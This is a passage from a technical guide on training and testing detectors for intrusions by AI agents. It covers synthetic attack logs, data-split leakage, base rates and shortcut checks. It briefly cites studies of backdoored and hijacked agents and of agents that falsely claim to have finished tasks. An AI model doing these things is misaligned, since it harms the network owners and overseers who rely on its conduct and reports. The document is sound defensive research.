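                 Failed reads   Machines   Typical gap   Port
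Attack a              2             1           6 s        22
Attack b              8             5         300 s       443
New (λ = 0.5)         5             3         153 s       232.5
```

In the interpolated attack, five failed reads on three machines is plausible, but port 232.5 doesn't exist, and the 153-second gap matches neither the fast agent nor the slow one. With only 30 attacks, even the two most similar may be this far apart. Text is even harder to interpolate, because nothing lies halfway between two program names. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *No Data?*, reject SMOTE for provenance graphs partly because the links between processes and files have to remain valid. Interpolation also can't produce a kind of attack that lies outside the range of the recorded ones.

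### Models that generate traffic and logs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. One turns random numbers into records, and the other learns to distinguish those records from real ones. A version called CTGAN handles tables that mix numbers and categories. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to real records, then generates a new record by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Both methods learn from the attacks the team already has, so 30 examples give them little training data.

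Logs are harder to generate than single network flows because their entries have to be consistent with each other. ProvSyn, a system by Huang and colleagues, generates structure and names separately. It first cuts small pieces out of a real provenance graph, starting from one process or file and following its connections within a time window. A graph model trained on 16,000 of these pieces generates new structures, and a filter blocks impossible links, such as a process cloning a network address. A small language model then fills in the program names and file paths.

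ProvSyn's graphs preserve the order of events but have no timestamps, so a detector can't learn anything about an agent's pace from them. They also contain ordinary activity rather than attacks, and Huang and colleagues use them to broaden what a detector treats as normal.

Microsoft's *Accelerating detection engineering using AI-assisted synthetic attack logs generation* (2026) describes a way to generate attack logs from an ATT&CK technique and a description of what the attacker did. One language-model agent drafts the log entries, a second reviews them, and a third suggests corrections, in a loop. This produced more of the expected entries than prompting a single model. But the synthetic logs still differed noticeably from real ones in process paths, command arguments and service names, and a classifier could use any of these differences as a shortcut.

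Microsoft scored the logs by recall, the share of expected entries for which the system produced a match. Another language model judged the matches, and could accept `forfiles.exe` in place of the program's full path. Recall doesn't penalise invented extra entries. Microsoft doesn't report training a detector on the logs, so its results show how closely the logs resemble real ones but not whether they improve detection. Such logs are better suited to checking early on that a detection rule fires, and Microsoft presents them as a supplement to lab attacks.

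### Simulators with hand-written attackers

A simulator can include a kind of attacker that nobody has recorded. The Malicious Agent Behavior Emulator simulates malicious AI agents in an imaginary company network, and its code is on GitHub under the account popescoup. In *Malicious Agent Behavior Emulator*, luca__popescu writes that the project began at cybersecurity hackathons, after a search for public recordings of AI-driven attacks found none. The simulated attacker, unlike the simulated staff, scans the internal network at high speed and tries everything it can reach.

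luca__popescu based this behaviour on incident reports and academic papers, but is new to the field and openly unsure how realistic it is. The behaviour fits a noisy agent like those in the Hugging Face intrusion. It would not fit an agent told to move slowly and touch few machines.

Training on a simulator can be circular. Suppose its author assumes that attacking agents pause two seconds between commands, scripts a tenth of a second, and staff at least ten seconds. A classifier trained on this data may learn to alert whenever the typical pause is between one and six seconds. Suppose it then catches all 500 new simulated attacks in a test. By the formula used earlier for perfect test results, its miss rate should be no more than 0.6 percent.

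That bound applies only to attacks from the same simulator. The detector would miss a real attacking agent with a typical gap of seven seconds and flag an authorised coding agent with a three-second gap. The 500 attacks are all based on one guess about how agents behave, so simulating another 5,000 would not make the result more trustworthy.

More elaborate simulators have the same weakness. Cisco Talos' *Introducing EvidenceForge* describes an open-source generator that produces more than 20 log formats from a single sequence of events, so a process has the same ID and start time in every log where it appears. The generator also adds the DNS lookup that should precede a connection and leaves out traffic that the simulated sensors couldn't have recorded.

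To imitate the bursts in which people work, EvidenceForge uses a Hawkes process, a model in which each action temporarily makes another more likely. In its usual form, the expected rate of actions at time t is:

```
rate(t) = μ + Σ α · e^(−β(t − tᵢ))
```

Here μ is the background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier actions, at times tᵢ. Each action raises the rate by α, and β determines how quickly that increase fades. Scheduled jobs follow a separate model with regular intervals and some random variation. If the attack's timing comes from a written storyline and the staff's from this formula, a classifier could learn to tell the two methods apart. Cisco Talos concedes that purely synthetic data won't always fool an experienced analyst, and a classifier may detect differences that an analyst would overlook.

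Running real commands doesn't fully solve the problem. *AttackMate* (2026), which presents a tool for scripting attacks, notes that emulators often leave traces in logs that make them easy to tell from a human attacker. A partial remedy is to give simulated attackers and harmless users the same wide range of pauses, so that the classifier can't rely on speed. However, the classifier will then also ignore any real difference in speed.

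### Rebuilding attacks from written reports

Published incident reports can replace some of the simulator author's guesses. *APTInvestBench* screened 6,217 reports on hacking groups and built 56 attacks from a selection of them. Each attack has a scenario file containing the reported steps and added details that the report lacked, such as machine names, user accounts and exact times. Software built on EvidenceForge turned the file into matching logs and added ordinary activity around the attack. The benchmark also links each of 523 attack actions to the log records that prove it.

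The resulting dataset contains 16.4 million log records, of which 10,507 (0.064 percent) belong to attacks. Because the labels are separate from the logs, the developers could later divide one attack into 13 actions instead of nine without regenerating any data.

The reconstructions are still partly invented, and most of their source reports concern established groups such as Lazarus and APT29. A detector trained on them would probably learn to recognize human-driven attacks and patterns introduced by the generator. A team could apply the same method to the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would have to invent most of the failed actions that the published timeline omits.

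*APTInvestBench* also shows that a stable average can hide large changes in individual results. Eleven language models investigated ten of the attacks, first with all the logs and then with endpoint logs alone. The comparison covered only actions that either set of logs could prove. The models' reports cited sufficient evidence for 27.5 percent of these actions with all the logs and 25.9 percent with endpoint logs alone. But 35.5 percent of the actions supported in the first reports were no longer supported in the second, while other actions gained support.

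The endpoint logs still held enough evidence, so missing logs can't explain those losses. In 72.7 percent of the losses, the model's searches never returned a complete set of evidence. In the rest, the searches returned one, but the model didn't cite it in its report. Some of the change may also be due to chance, because each model carried out the two investigations separately.

These figures measure investigators' reports, so they don't show how much a detector would lose without network logs. But a team comparing two versions of a detector by their totals can make the same mistake. If each version catches ten attacks but only five are the same, the totals are equal even though the new version misses five attacks the old one caught.

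### Checking whether synthetic data helps

To detect circularity, the team should train on synthetic data and test on real runs. It should train one detector on real data, another on synthetic data and a third on both, then test all three on the same held-out real attacks at the same false-positive rate. A fourth detector, trained on real data with the attacks duplicated, would show whether any improvement came merely from having more attacks in the training data.

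Some studies, including *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification and Statistical Evaluation of Adversarial Learning* (Zarkadis, 2026), also reverse the test by training on real data and testing on synthetic data. This shows whether an existing detector classifies the generated attacks as attacks. A generator could pass by producing only easy cases, so this test can't replace training on synthetic data and testing on real data.

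*Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) reports the three-way comparison on three network datasets. The last three columns give F1 scores on real data, averaged over the attack and harmless classes. The KS distance measures how far the synthetic distribution of a typical feature is from the real one, with 0 meaning they are identical.

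| Dataset | Features | KS distance | Real only | Synthetic only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CICIDS2017 | 78 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 45 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Kitsune | 7 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

Vela and Pellicer emphasise the 0.96 on CICIDS2017, but the detector trained on synthetic data did poorly on the other two datasets. On UNSW-NB15, it caught only about 20 percent of attacks, and about 84 percent of its alerts were false. On Kitsune, it caught every attack by flagging almost everything. Adding synthetic data to real data made no meaningful difference on these two datasets and lowered the score on CICIDS2017. Vela and Pellicer attribute that drop to a change in the mix of classes, with harmless traffic making up about 78 percent of the combined training set.

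They suggest that training on synthetic data alone works best with at least 30 numeric features, but the detector trained on synthetic UNSW-NB15 data did badly even though that dataset has 45. The KS distance between real and synthetic data doesn't reliably predict detector performance either, since Kitsune's synthetic data was the closest match but produced the worst detector. The measure compares one feature at a time, so it can miss combinations of features that never occur in real traffic. Even the good result on CICIDS2017 shows little about how well the detector would catch new attackers, because the generator learned from the same dataset used for the test.

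*GMA-SAWGAN-GP* (2026) set a harder test by withholding whole types of attack from training. It used NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of KDD99. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, adding GAN-generated examples raised one neural network's detection of unseen probing attacks from 51.4 to 72.5 percent, but another network's detection fell from 44.9 to 39.5 percent. Margins of error were often around ten points, so the smaller changes may be noise.

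In *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), Gupta, Liu and colleagues report a larger improvement. They trained a detector on CICIDS2017 and tested it on the institute's 2018 dataset, which comes from a much larger network. Their method selects traffic that is typical of the new network but unusual for the old one, has a person label it, then generates more examples of the rare attacks. The overall F1 score rose from 0.60 to 0.86, and the score for the "Infiltration" class rose from 0.001 to 0.30. But this comparison is between no adaptation and the full method, so it can't separate the effect of the generated data from that of the newly labelled real data.

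Huang and colleagues tested ProvSyn's extra harmless activity with four detectors on six datasets. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to attacks and harmless activity, rose in 19 of the 24 combinations, stayed the same in four and fell in one. The largest rise was from 0.17 to 0.55; random guessing scores 0.5. The detectors remained weak, with no F-score above 0.18. Two of the published correlation coefficients are outside the possible range of −1 to 1, so the table needs checking before anyone relies on its details.

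None of these studies includes an attack by an AI agent. Until a team runs the comparison on its own staged attacks, it has more reason to use synthetic data to try out rules and vary harmless activity than to replace recorded attacks.

### Methods that need fewer attacks

Four approaches reduce the number of labelled attacks a team needs.

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Typical failure |
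|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Clean recordings of normal activity | Attacks look unusual and legitimate work doesn't | New legitimate software causes alerts |
| Nearest-example classification | A few labelled sessions of each kind | Similar sessions deserve the same label | An irrelevant feature decides which session is nearest |
| Pretraining | Many unlabelled logs and a few labelled attacks | Patterns in ordinary logs help to recognise attacks | The network or its software changes |
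| Rules based on an agent's needs | Knowledge of attacks, and harmless logs to test the rules | The attacker must take a step that leaves a record | Authorised agents take the same step |

### Anomaly detection and its critics

Anomaly detection seems well suited to a new kind of attacker because it needs no attack examples. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson explained why it had rarely worked in practice for network intrusions. One reason is the closed-world assumption described earlier. Another is that mistakes do far more harm than in a task like recommending books, since every false alarm takes an analyst's time and a single missed intrusion can be a disaster.

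They also pointed to a "semantic gap" between unusual and malicious. An alert may correctly flag an account's first contact with a server, but the analyst still has to find out whether the contact is malicious. Normal traffic varies so much, even within one network, that unusual events are common. Without good public data, researchers can't easily show that a detector works.

Vela and Pellicer treat this mainly as a problem of opaque models, so they show how much each feature contributed to an alert. That makes an alert easier to investigate, but a fully explained anomaly may still be harmless. Authorised agents make harmless anomalies more common because they take on new tasks and their behaviour changes with each software update.

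Sommer and Paxson advised researchers using machine learning to choose a narrow target and understand what the detector is responding to. A team might therefore model one service account that runs the same five jobs every night, rather than the whole company. It should also train the detector on data from its own network. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites work by D'Hooge and colleagues in which models trained without labels did substantially worse, on average, on a different dataset.

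### Comparing sessions with a few stored examples

Nearest-example classification stores a few labelled sessions and gives each new session the label of the stored session it most resembles. The honeypot experiments identified models in much the same way, from a few stored traces. The result depends heavily on how the team measures similarity.

```
                       Failed reads   Machines   Megabytes sent
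Stored attack               6             4            500
Stored harmless session     1             1             20
New session                 5             1             30
```

On the first two columns alone, the new session is 3.2 units from the attack and 4.0 from the harmless session, so the classifier labels it an attack. Adding the third column, the number of megabytes, changes the distances to 470 and 10.8, and the classifier labels the session harmless. The third column determines the result only because its values are larger.

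Rescaling the columns prevents one unit of measurement from dominating, but the team still has to decide which features matter. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to be able to analyse stolen data inside the victim's network and send out only the valuable parts, so the amount of data sent would be misleading however it is rescaled. Like the honeypot classifier, this one needs an "unknown" answer, which it can give when the nearest example is too far away.

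### Pretraining on unlabelled logs

Pretraining lets a model learn the structure of logs before it is trained on any labelled attacks. For example, a training program hides the middle process in "web server, ?, `cat`" and adjusts the model until it can predict it. After millions of such examples, the model can turn a session into a list of numbers that captures which programs usually start each other and which files they open. A team then trains a small classifier on those numbers, using the few labelled attacks it has.

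*DUPIN* (2026) combines unsupervised pretraining with a few attack examples, and argues that detectors still need to learn from attacks. Its evaluation uses 25 sets of attacks from four sources. When the model is tested on attacks from one source, its training data excludes all other attacks by the same red team. This gives much better evidence than a random split would, although the 25 sets are closer to four independent attackers than to 25.

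Training a model to predict ordinary, unlabelled logs assumes that what it learns will also help it recognise attacks. The model could predict logs well by learning the nightly backup in detail while learning little about the rare commands that matter in an intrusion. It may also need retraining after a major software update, and if the unlabelled logs include an intruder's activity, the model would learn from that too.

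### Rules based on what an agent needs

A team can also write rules without any recorded attacks by working out what an attacking agent must do. The agent has to reach a language model, and in most intrusions it also has to obtain credentials and move to other machines.

The first need looks like the most specific sign of an agent. A rule that flags calls to model providers from a machine with no reason to make them could catch malware such as LAMEHUG. The rule would fail if the model ran on the infected machine or the harness ran on the attacker's computer. An authorised coding agent on a developer's laptop may also make the same calls all day.

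A model that runs locally leaves different evidence, such as a very large file, heavy memory use or unexpected graphics processor activity. These signs can reveal a model on an ordinary office computer, but not on a server that already runs AI software.

Elastic bases its case for outcome rules on the other two needs, credentials and movement, which matter wherever the model runs. One rule could flag an account that reads a stored password it has never used before. Another could flag an account that logs in to a machine for the first time. Both rules will sometimes flag authorised agents, so the team may want to alert only when both events occur in the same session.

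Suppose authorised agents run 500 sessions a day, of which 10 percent trigger the password rule and 5 percent the login rule:

```
Password rule alone:                500 × 0.10         =  50 alerts a day
Login rule alone:                   500 × 0.05         =  25 alerts a day
Both, if unrelated:                 500 × 0.10 × 0.05  =  2.5 alerts a day
Both, if every login needs a
newly read password:                                      25 alerts a day
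```

The last case is realistic for an agent that installs software on new servers, because it has to read a password before each login. Also requiring that the account have no open task on the new machine could remove most of those alerts, if the company keeps its task records up to date. The combined rule would still miss an agent that steals a password in one session and uses it in another, so the team should link the two events by the credential as well as by the session.

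## Testing on attackers, networks and periods not used in training

Whatever data a detector is trained on, it will face attackers that nobody has recorded, and the most common test doesn't measure how well it detects them. In that test, developers pool all their recorded sessions, hold back a random fifth for testing and train on the rest. This puts sessions from the same run in both the training and test sets, so the detector only has to recognise the rest of an attack it was partly trained on. If each run has five sessions, there is a 99.8 percent chance that the training set contains at least one session from the same run as a given test session.

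### How much the split changes the score

Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, measured this effect on classifiers that identify the type of application behind encrypted traffic. One dataset has 75 recordings, each of a single application. With a random split, their model had a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over all classes) of 0.992. When they kept each recording whole, it scored 0.567. Part of this drop occurred instead because some applications had only one or two recordings, so keeping recordings whole could remove an application from training entirely.

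Results differed on the study's second dataset, which came from a national research network. Keeping all data from the same day or client machine in either the training set or the test set made no measurable difference, but testing only on servers absent from training lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.59. Which split reveals a weakness therefore depends on how the data was collected.

Recordings of AI agents have the same problem. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested detectors that look for signs of manipulation in an agent's tool calls. The main dataset has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacks, built on 80 tasks. The scores below are AUROC values, the probability that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless session, so guessing would score 0.5.

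| What the detector reads | Random split | Unseen tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tool names, response lengths and a code for the arguments | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of the arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Zavrak concludes that the detector without the text had largely memorised which tools go with which task. The best classifier using the text scored 0.975 on unseen tasks but flagged 7.1 percent of harmless sessions.

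Even the scores on unseen tasks may be too high. Every attack targeted one model, glm-4-flash, while eight models produced the harmless sessions. A detector that reads the text could therefore be partly recognising glm-4-flash's style. Zavrak acknowledges this risk but had too few harmless glm-4-flash sessions to test it. The detectors also read the agent's tool calls, which a network defender can't see if the harness runs on the attacker's computer.

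### Six ways to divide the data

A team can avoid splitting any run between training and test data, or go further and exclude from training everything that involves a particular model, harness, objective, network or period. This table lists the tests from the mildest to what is usually the most severe.

| Kept out of training | What is new in the test | What both sides may still share |
|---|---|---|
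| Whole runs | Only the particular attempt | Model, harness, objective and network |
| One model | The model's choice of commands | The harness's time limits and habits |
| One harness | Time limits, parallel commands, memory settings | Machines and harmless background activity |
| One objective | The files, accounts and techniques involved | The attacker's software |
| One network | Machines, names, software and staff | Attack tools |
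| A later period | Potentially all of the above | Whatever has not changed since |

The order is only a rough guide, as the research-network data shows. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) records which addresses, address pairs and connections appear in both the training and test data, rather than ranking splits by severity. A team should do the same with accounts, machines and campaigns, because a split's name doesn't guarantee that it separated them.

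Studies disagree most about how well detectors work on unseen models. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) reports that detectors of tampered agents were right 92.7 percent of the time on the model they were trained on but 49.2 percent on others, which is about chance. *AgentShield* (2026), which places fake tools and credentials among those an agent can use, reports an F1 score of 0.996 on familiar models and 0.990 on new ones. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a classifier that spots agents that wrongly claim to have finished a task had an average AUROC of about 0.9 on unseen models but only 0.69 on unseen subject areas.

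These detectors are designed to detect different things, none of them intrusions, so a team can't take a typical figure from their results. The first detector's accuracy recovered to 90.6 percent when its input included the identity of the model being examined. A victim rarely knows which model is attacking, although the traps that Pasquini and colleagues built can sometimes identify it.

New kinds of attack and new environments can be even harder for detectors. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, one classifier caught every known attack in the repaired CICIDS2017 data but only 40 percent of attacks from families left out of its training. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* trained detectors on one collection of agent sessions and tested them on another. Their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, although one of the detector types reached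 0.996 when trained and tested within the second collection.

The team has to divide the harmless sessions in the same way. If it excludes attacks that used OpenCode from training but includes programmers' ordinary OpenCode sessions, the detector may learn to treat OpenCode as harmless. The test will then understate how well the detector handles new harnesses. Leaving the test harness out of both the attack and the harmless training sessions avoids this.

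A real attacker may bring a new model, harness and objective to a new network at once. The 180 combinations planned earlier can't test this well, because holding out one model, one harness, one objective and one network would leave only 48 runs for training and one for testing. It is more practical to vary one factor at a time during development and stage a few entirely new attacks for the final test.

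### Reading a results table

In this invented example, the team has run each of those 180 combinations once. It sets the alert threshold on the training data, aiming for a 1 percent false-positive rate, and doesn't change it afterwards. In each row, the team rotates what it holds out until it has tested every run. A run counts as caught if any of its sessions raises an alert.

| Kept out of training (invented figures) | Runs caught | False-positive rate |
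|---|---:|---:|
| Random sessions | 176 of 180 (98%) | 1.0% |
| Whole runs | 164 of 180 (91%) | 1.1% |
| One model at a time | 157 of 180 (87%) | 1.1% |
| One harness at a time | 74 of 180 (41%) | 1.2% |
| One objective at a time | 146 of 180 (81%) | 1.1% |
| One network at a time | 137 of 180 (76%) | 6.0% |

The first two rows differ because the random split put parts of the test runs in the training data. The detector did only slightly worse when the models were also unseen, but it missed half the attacks when the harnesses were unseen. Much of what it learned was therefore probably specific to the harnesses it was trained on.

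Before accepting that explanation, the team should check whether the smaller training set caused the drop. Holding out a harness leaves 120 runs for training, while holding out a fifth of the runs leaves 144. If a detector trained on 120 randomly chosen whole runs still catches about 90 percent, the smaller training set isn't the cause.

The 41 percent also needs to be broken down by harness. If the detector caught 53 of 60 runs with the first harness, 18 of 60 with the second and 3 of 60 with the third, the average would not describe its performance on any of them, and a fourth harness could give any result.

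The last row shows a different fault. On an unseen network, the detector still catches three quarters of the attacks, but it raises about six times as many false alarms as intended, which a new customer would notice on the first day. The team could reset the threshold using harmless sessions from the new network, but would then have to remeasure the detection rate, because the detector misses more attacks when the threshold is stricter.

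The table has no row for a later period because the team staged all its attacks in one month.

### Testing in order of time

The basic rules for testing by date come from research on malware. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two published malware classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 percent of them malicious. In ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten random parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine, the classifiers had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

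Random splits had let the classifiers train on malware that was related to the test malware but appeared later. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore require every training example to be older than every test example. They took this rule from earlier work and added two of their own.

Their second rule is that harmless and malicious examples must come from the same period. A team that combined staff logs from 2024 with agentic attacks from 2026 would break this rule, and its detector could tell the two apart by software version.

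The third rule is that the test set must contain a realistic share of attacks. An unrealistic 90 percent malware in both training and testing completely hid the second classifier's decline, because it still scored 0.96 on later apps. With the same training data but 10 percent malware in the test set, it scored 0.30.

To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues score each month separately and calculate the area under the resulting curve:

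```
AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ (f(k) + f(k+1)) / 2,   for k = 1 to N − 1
```

Here f(k) is the score in month k, such as F1, and N is the number of months. A detector with a perfect score every month has an AUT of 1. Over two years, a neural network had the highest AUT, 0.64, although the first classifier did better for the first few months. A team that retrains often might therefore prefer the first classifier.

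Pendlebury and colleagues' rule of thumb was at least 1,000 apps in each time slot. A team with 60 staged attacks can't calculate a meaningful monthly score, but it can compare an earlier period with a later one.

### Leaks that survive a good split

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and a third helped settle disputes. Every paper had at least three of the mistakes. In 90 percent, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem. In 73 percent, training relied to some extent on information that wouldn't be available in practice, which Arp and colleagues call data snooping.

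Data snooping can happen even when the team has divided its runs correctly. Many detectors read events in overlapping windows. If each window holds 20 events and a new one starts every five events, neighbouring windows share 15 events. One window can land in the training set and the next in the test set, so the detector is tested partly on events it was trained on. *ST-GAT* (2026) avoids this by starting each window where the last one ended.

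Rescaling can also leak information from the test data into training. If the team rescales session lengths using an average calculated from all its data before splitting, the training data already reflects the test sessions. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* recommends calculating such statistics from past data only.

Guerra and colleagues warn that choosing the alert threshold on the test set causes a similar problem. The detector's makers won't have labels for next month's attacks, so they should set the threshold on a validation set, a third group of runs that they don't use for training or the final test.

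Removing duplicates helps, but it does not fully separate training data from test data. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) describes a split of about 2.5 million network records in which no identical record appears on both sides, but acknowledges that closely related records from the same attack scenario still can.

### What a low base rate does to the alerts

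A detector can pass all these tests and still produce mostly false alerts. In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used Bayes' theorem to calculate precision, the share of alerts that are correct:

```
precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

π = base rate
T = detection rate (the share of attacks caught)
F = false-positive rate
```

Suppose one session in a million is an attack, and the detector catches 95 percent of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent:

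```
precision = (0.000001 × 0.95) / (0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.999999 × 0.001)
          ≈ 0.00095, or about 0.1%
```

If one session in a million is an attack, a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate produces about 1,000 false alerts for each attack. Catching every attack would barely change this, because the false alerts come from the other 999,999 sessions. For about half the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly one in a million.

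All three quantities must use the same unit. Axelsson counted log records in a hypothetical system with a million records and two intrusions a day, where each intrusion affected ten records. Even a detector that flagged every intrusion record would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be correct. Axelsson expected staff to stop trusting a detector well before its false alerts outnumbered the real ones, but based this on studies of industrial control rooms, not security teams.

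Proving such a low false-positive rate takes a lot of harmless data. The earlier formula for the highest plausible miss rate after a perfect test also works for false alarms. To support a rate below one in a million, the team needs about 3 million independent harmless sessions with no alerts. Collecting them at 10,000 sessions a day would take 300 days, and longer in practice, because a backup job that runs every night doesn't provide a new independent example each time.

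If 30,000 independent harmless sessions produce no alerts, the false-positive rate is probably below one in 10,000. A company with 10,000 sessions a day would then get at most about one false alert a day. Most alerts would still be false, but a small team could investigate them all.

Published tests of agent detectors rarely include this calculation. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test sets that contained both classes. None of the eleven varied that share. In the paper's own experiment, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6 percent when 2 percent of sessions were attacks. Precision ranged from 3.9 to 11.7 percent when only the proportion of harmless cases that were hard to classify changed.

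### Checking for shortcuts

A detector may pass a held-out test because the training and test data share a shortcut. Arp and colleagues showed this with Android apps. They trained a classifier on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores, and it caught 96.4 percent of the malware. One of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was a link to the Google Play website. When they took both kinds of app from Google Play, it caught 84.6 percent. Similarly, a detector trained on attacks from a cyber range and harmless sessions from an office could learn to distinguish the range from the office instead of attacks from harmless activity.

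A quick first check is to train a simple classifier on one identifying column, such as the machine name. In Sharma and colleagues' single-application recordings, the server address alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.999 with a random split. The recording's identifier alone gave 0.983, but this fell to zero when they put each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set. If the machine name predicts attacks well in a held-out test, the team should fix the data before training anything more complex.

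Next, the team should remove one group of features at a time, first addresses, then hostnames, then timing, restoring each group before removing the next. After each removal, it should retrain the detector and repeat the held-out tests. If two columns carry the same information, such as a machine's name and its address, the team also has to remove them together, or the detector can rely on the one that remains.

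Suppose removing timing data lowers the hypothetical detector's score on random sessions from 98 to 95 percent but raises its score on unseen harnesses from 41 to 70 percent. Timing was then a shortcut that worked only for harnesses seen in training. If both scores instead fell sharply, timing might be a real clue or a shortcut that all three harnesses share.

Changing how the data is split can't replace this check. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, random splitting raised the share of attacks caught by up to 14 percentage points compared with keeping recordings whole. The difference almost disappeared when the features included calendar timestamps, because the detector could infer the labels from the dates under either split.

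The team can also replay recorded attacks more slowly by multiplying the gaps between events by 10 or 100. If the detector stops raising alerts, it depends on the attack's speed. A slowed recording isn't fully realistic, because connections might time out and sessions might split differently, so the team should also stage a few new runs in which the agent itself waits between actions.

Testers should then run harmless agents through the same cyber range, with the same harnesses, accounts and starting machines as the attackers, but with ordinary tasks such as repairing a web server. If the detector flags most of them, it has learned to recognise agents or the range. Testers can also stage a few attacks on a copy of the office system, because a detector that has learned to recognise the range may miss them.

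Finally, the team should try a much simpler detector on the same test. Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, a detector built from neural networks, with a rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the rule caught 99.6 percent of the attack traffic and Kitsune caught 88.2 percent. The recorded attack sent so many packets that counting them was enough to detect it. The test was therefore too easy to justify a complex detector or to show that packet counting is a good one.

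### Keeping the detector up to date

When a new model or harness appears, the team should stage attacks with it and run the existing detector on the recordings before adding any of them to the training data. This test is the closest the team can come to measuring how the detector handles an attacker that was not in its training data, and it can't be done after the detector has trained on the recordings. The team should also keep some of the new runs out of training permanently, so that it can test later versions of the detector on them.

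The team also needs to set aside a sealed test set before development begins. The set should contain at least one model, one harness and one network that appear nowhere else in the data. Someone outside the development team can hold it and report only the results. If the developers change the detector in response to those results, the set has become part of development and the team needs to replace it.

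The team should decide in advance how large a drop in the detection rate will trigger retraining, because after a bad result it may be tempted to dismiss the new attacks as unusual. Suppose a detector normally catches 90 percent of attacks, and the team tests it on 20 independent runs of each new harness. The team could agree to retrain if the detector catches 15 or fewer. If the detection rate is still 90 percent, this rule will trigger retraining by chance about 4 percent of the time. If the rate has fallen to 60 percent, the rule will trigger retraining about 95 percent of the time.

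False alarms need a separate limit because their rate can rise on later traffic. In *Adversarial Robustness*, three classifiers with thresholds set for a 1 percent false-positive rate had rates of 1.4 to 1.6 percent on later traffic from the same five-day dataset. The change could be much larger over months of software updates.

A detector can be retrained on only some of the new sessions. Each month, Pendlebury and colleagues labelled the apps that their first classifier had classified with the least confidence, then retrained it with those labels. Labelling 709 apps over two years raised its AUT from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling 7,189 raised it to 0.80, and labelling all 71,988 raised it only to 0.82. A team watching for intrusions might gain less, because a detector can misclassify a new kind of attacker with high confidence, and those sessions would then not be selected for labelling. An extended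 version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

### What a test report must state

Readers can judge a detector's results only if the test report includes the following:

- **The attacks:** the number of independent intrusions and campaigns, the models and harnesses with their versions, the objectives and networks, and the recording dates.
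- **The split:** what the team kept out of training, and which machines, accounts, addresses or campaigns still appear on both sides.
- **The threshold:** its value and the data the team used to set it.
- **Detection:** attacks caught and missed for each held-out model, harness, objective, network and period, with the highest miss rate that remains plausible. The report must say whether it counts events, sessions or intrusions, and how long the first alert took.
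- **False alarms:** the number of harmless sessions, with separate false-positive rates for staff, scripts and authorised agents, and the expected number of false alerts per day.
- **Precision:** the result at several plausible base rates, because nobody knows the true one.
- **Shortcuts:** results without addresses, hostnames and timing, on slowed attacks and on harmless agents in the range, and the score of a simple detector on the same test.
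- **Required records:** the logs the detector needs, and how its results change when one is missing.
- **Upkeep:** the date of the last test on a new model or harness, how often the team has opened the sealed set, and the drop that triggers retraining.
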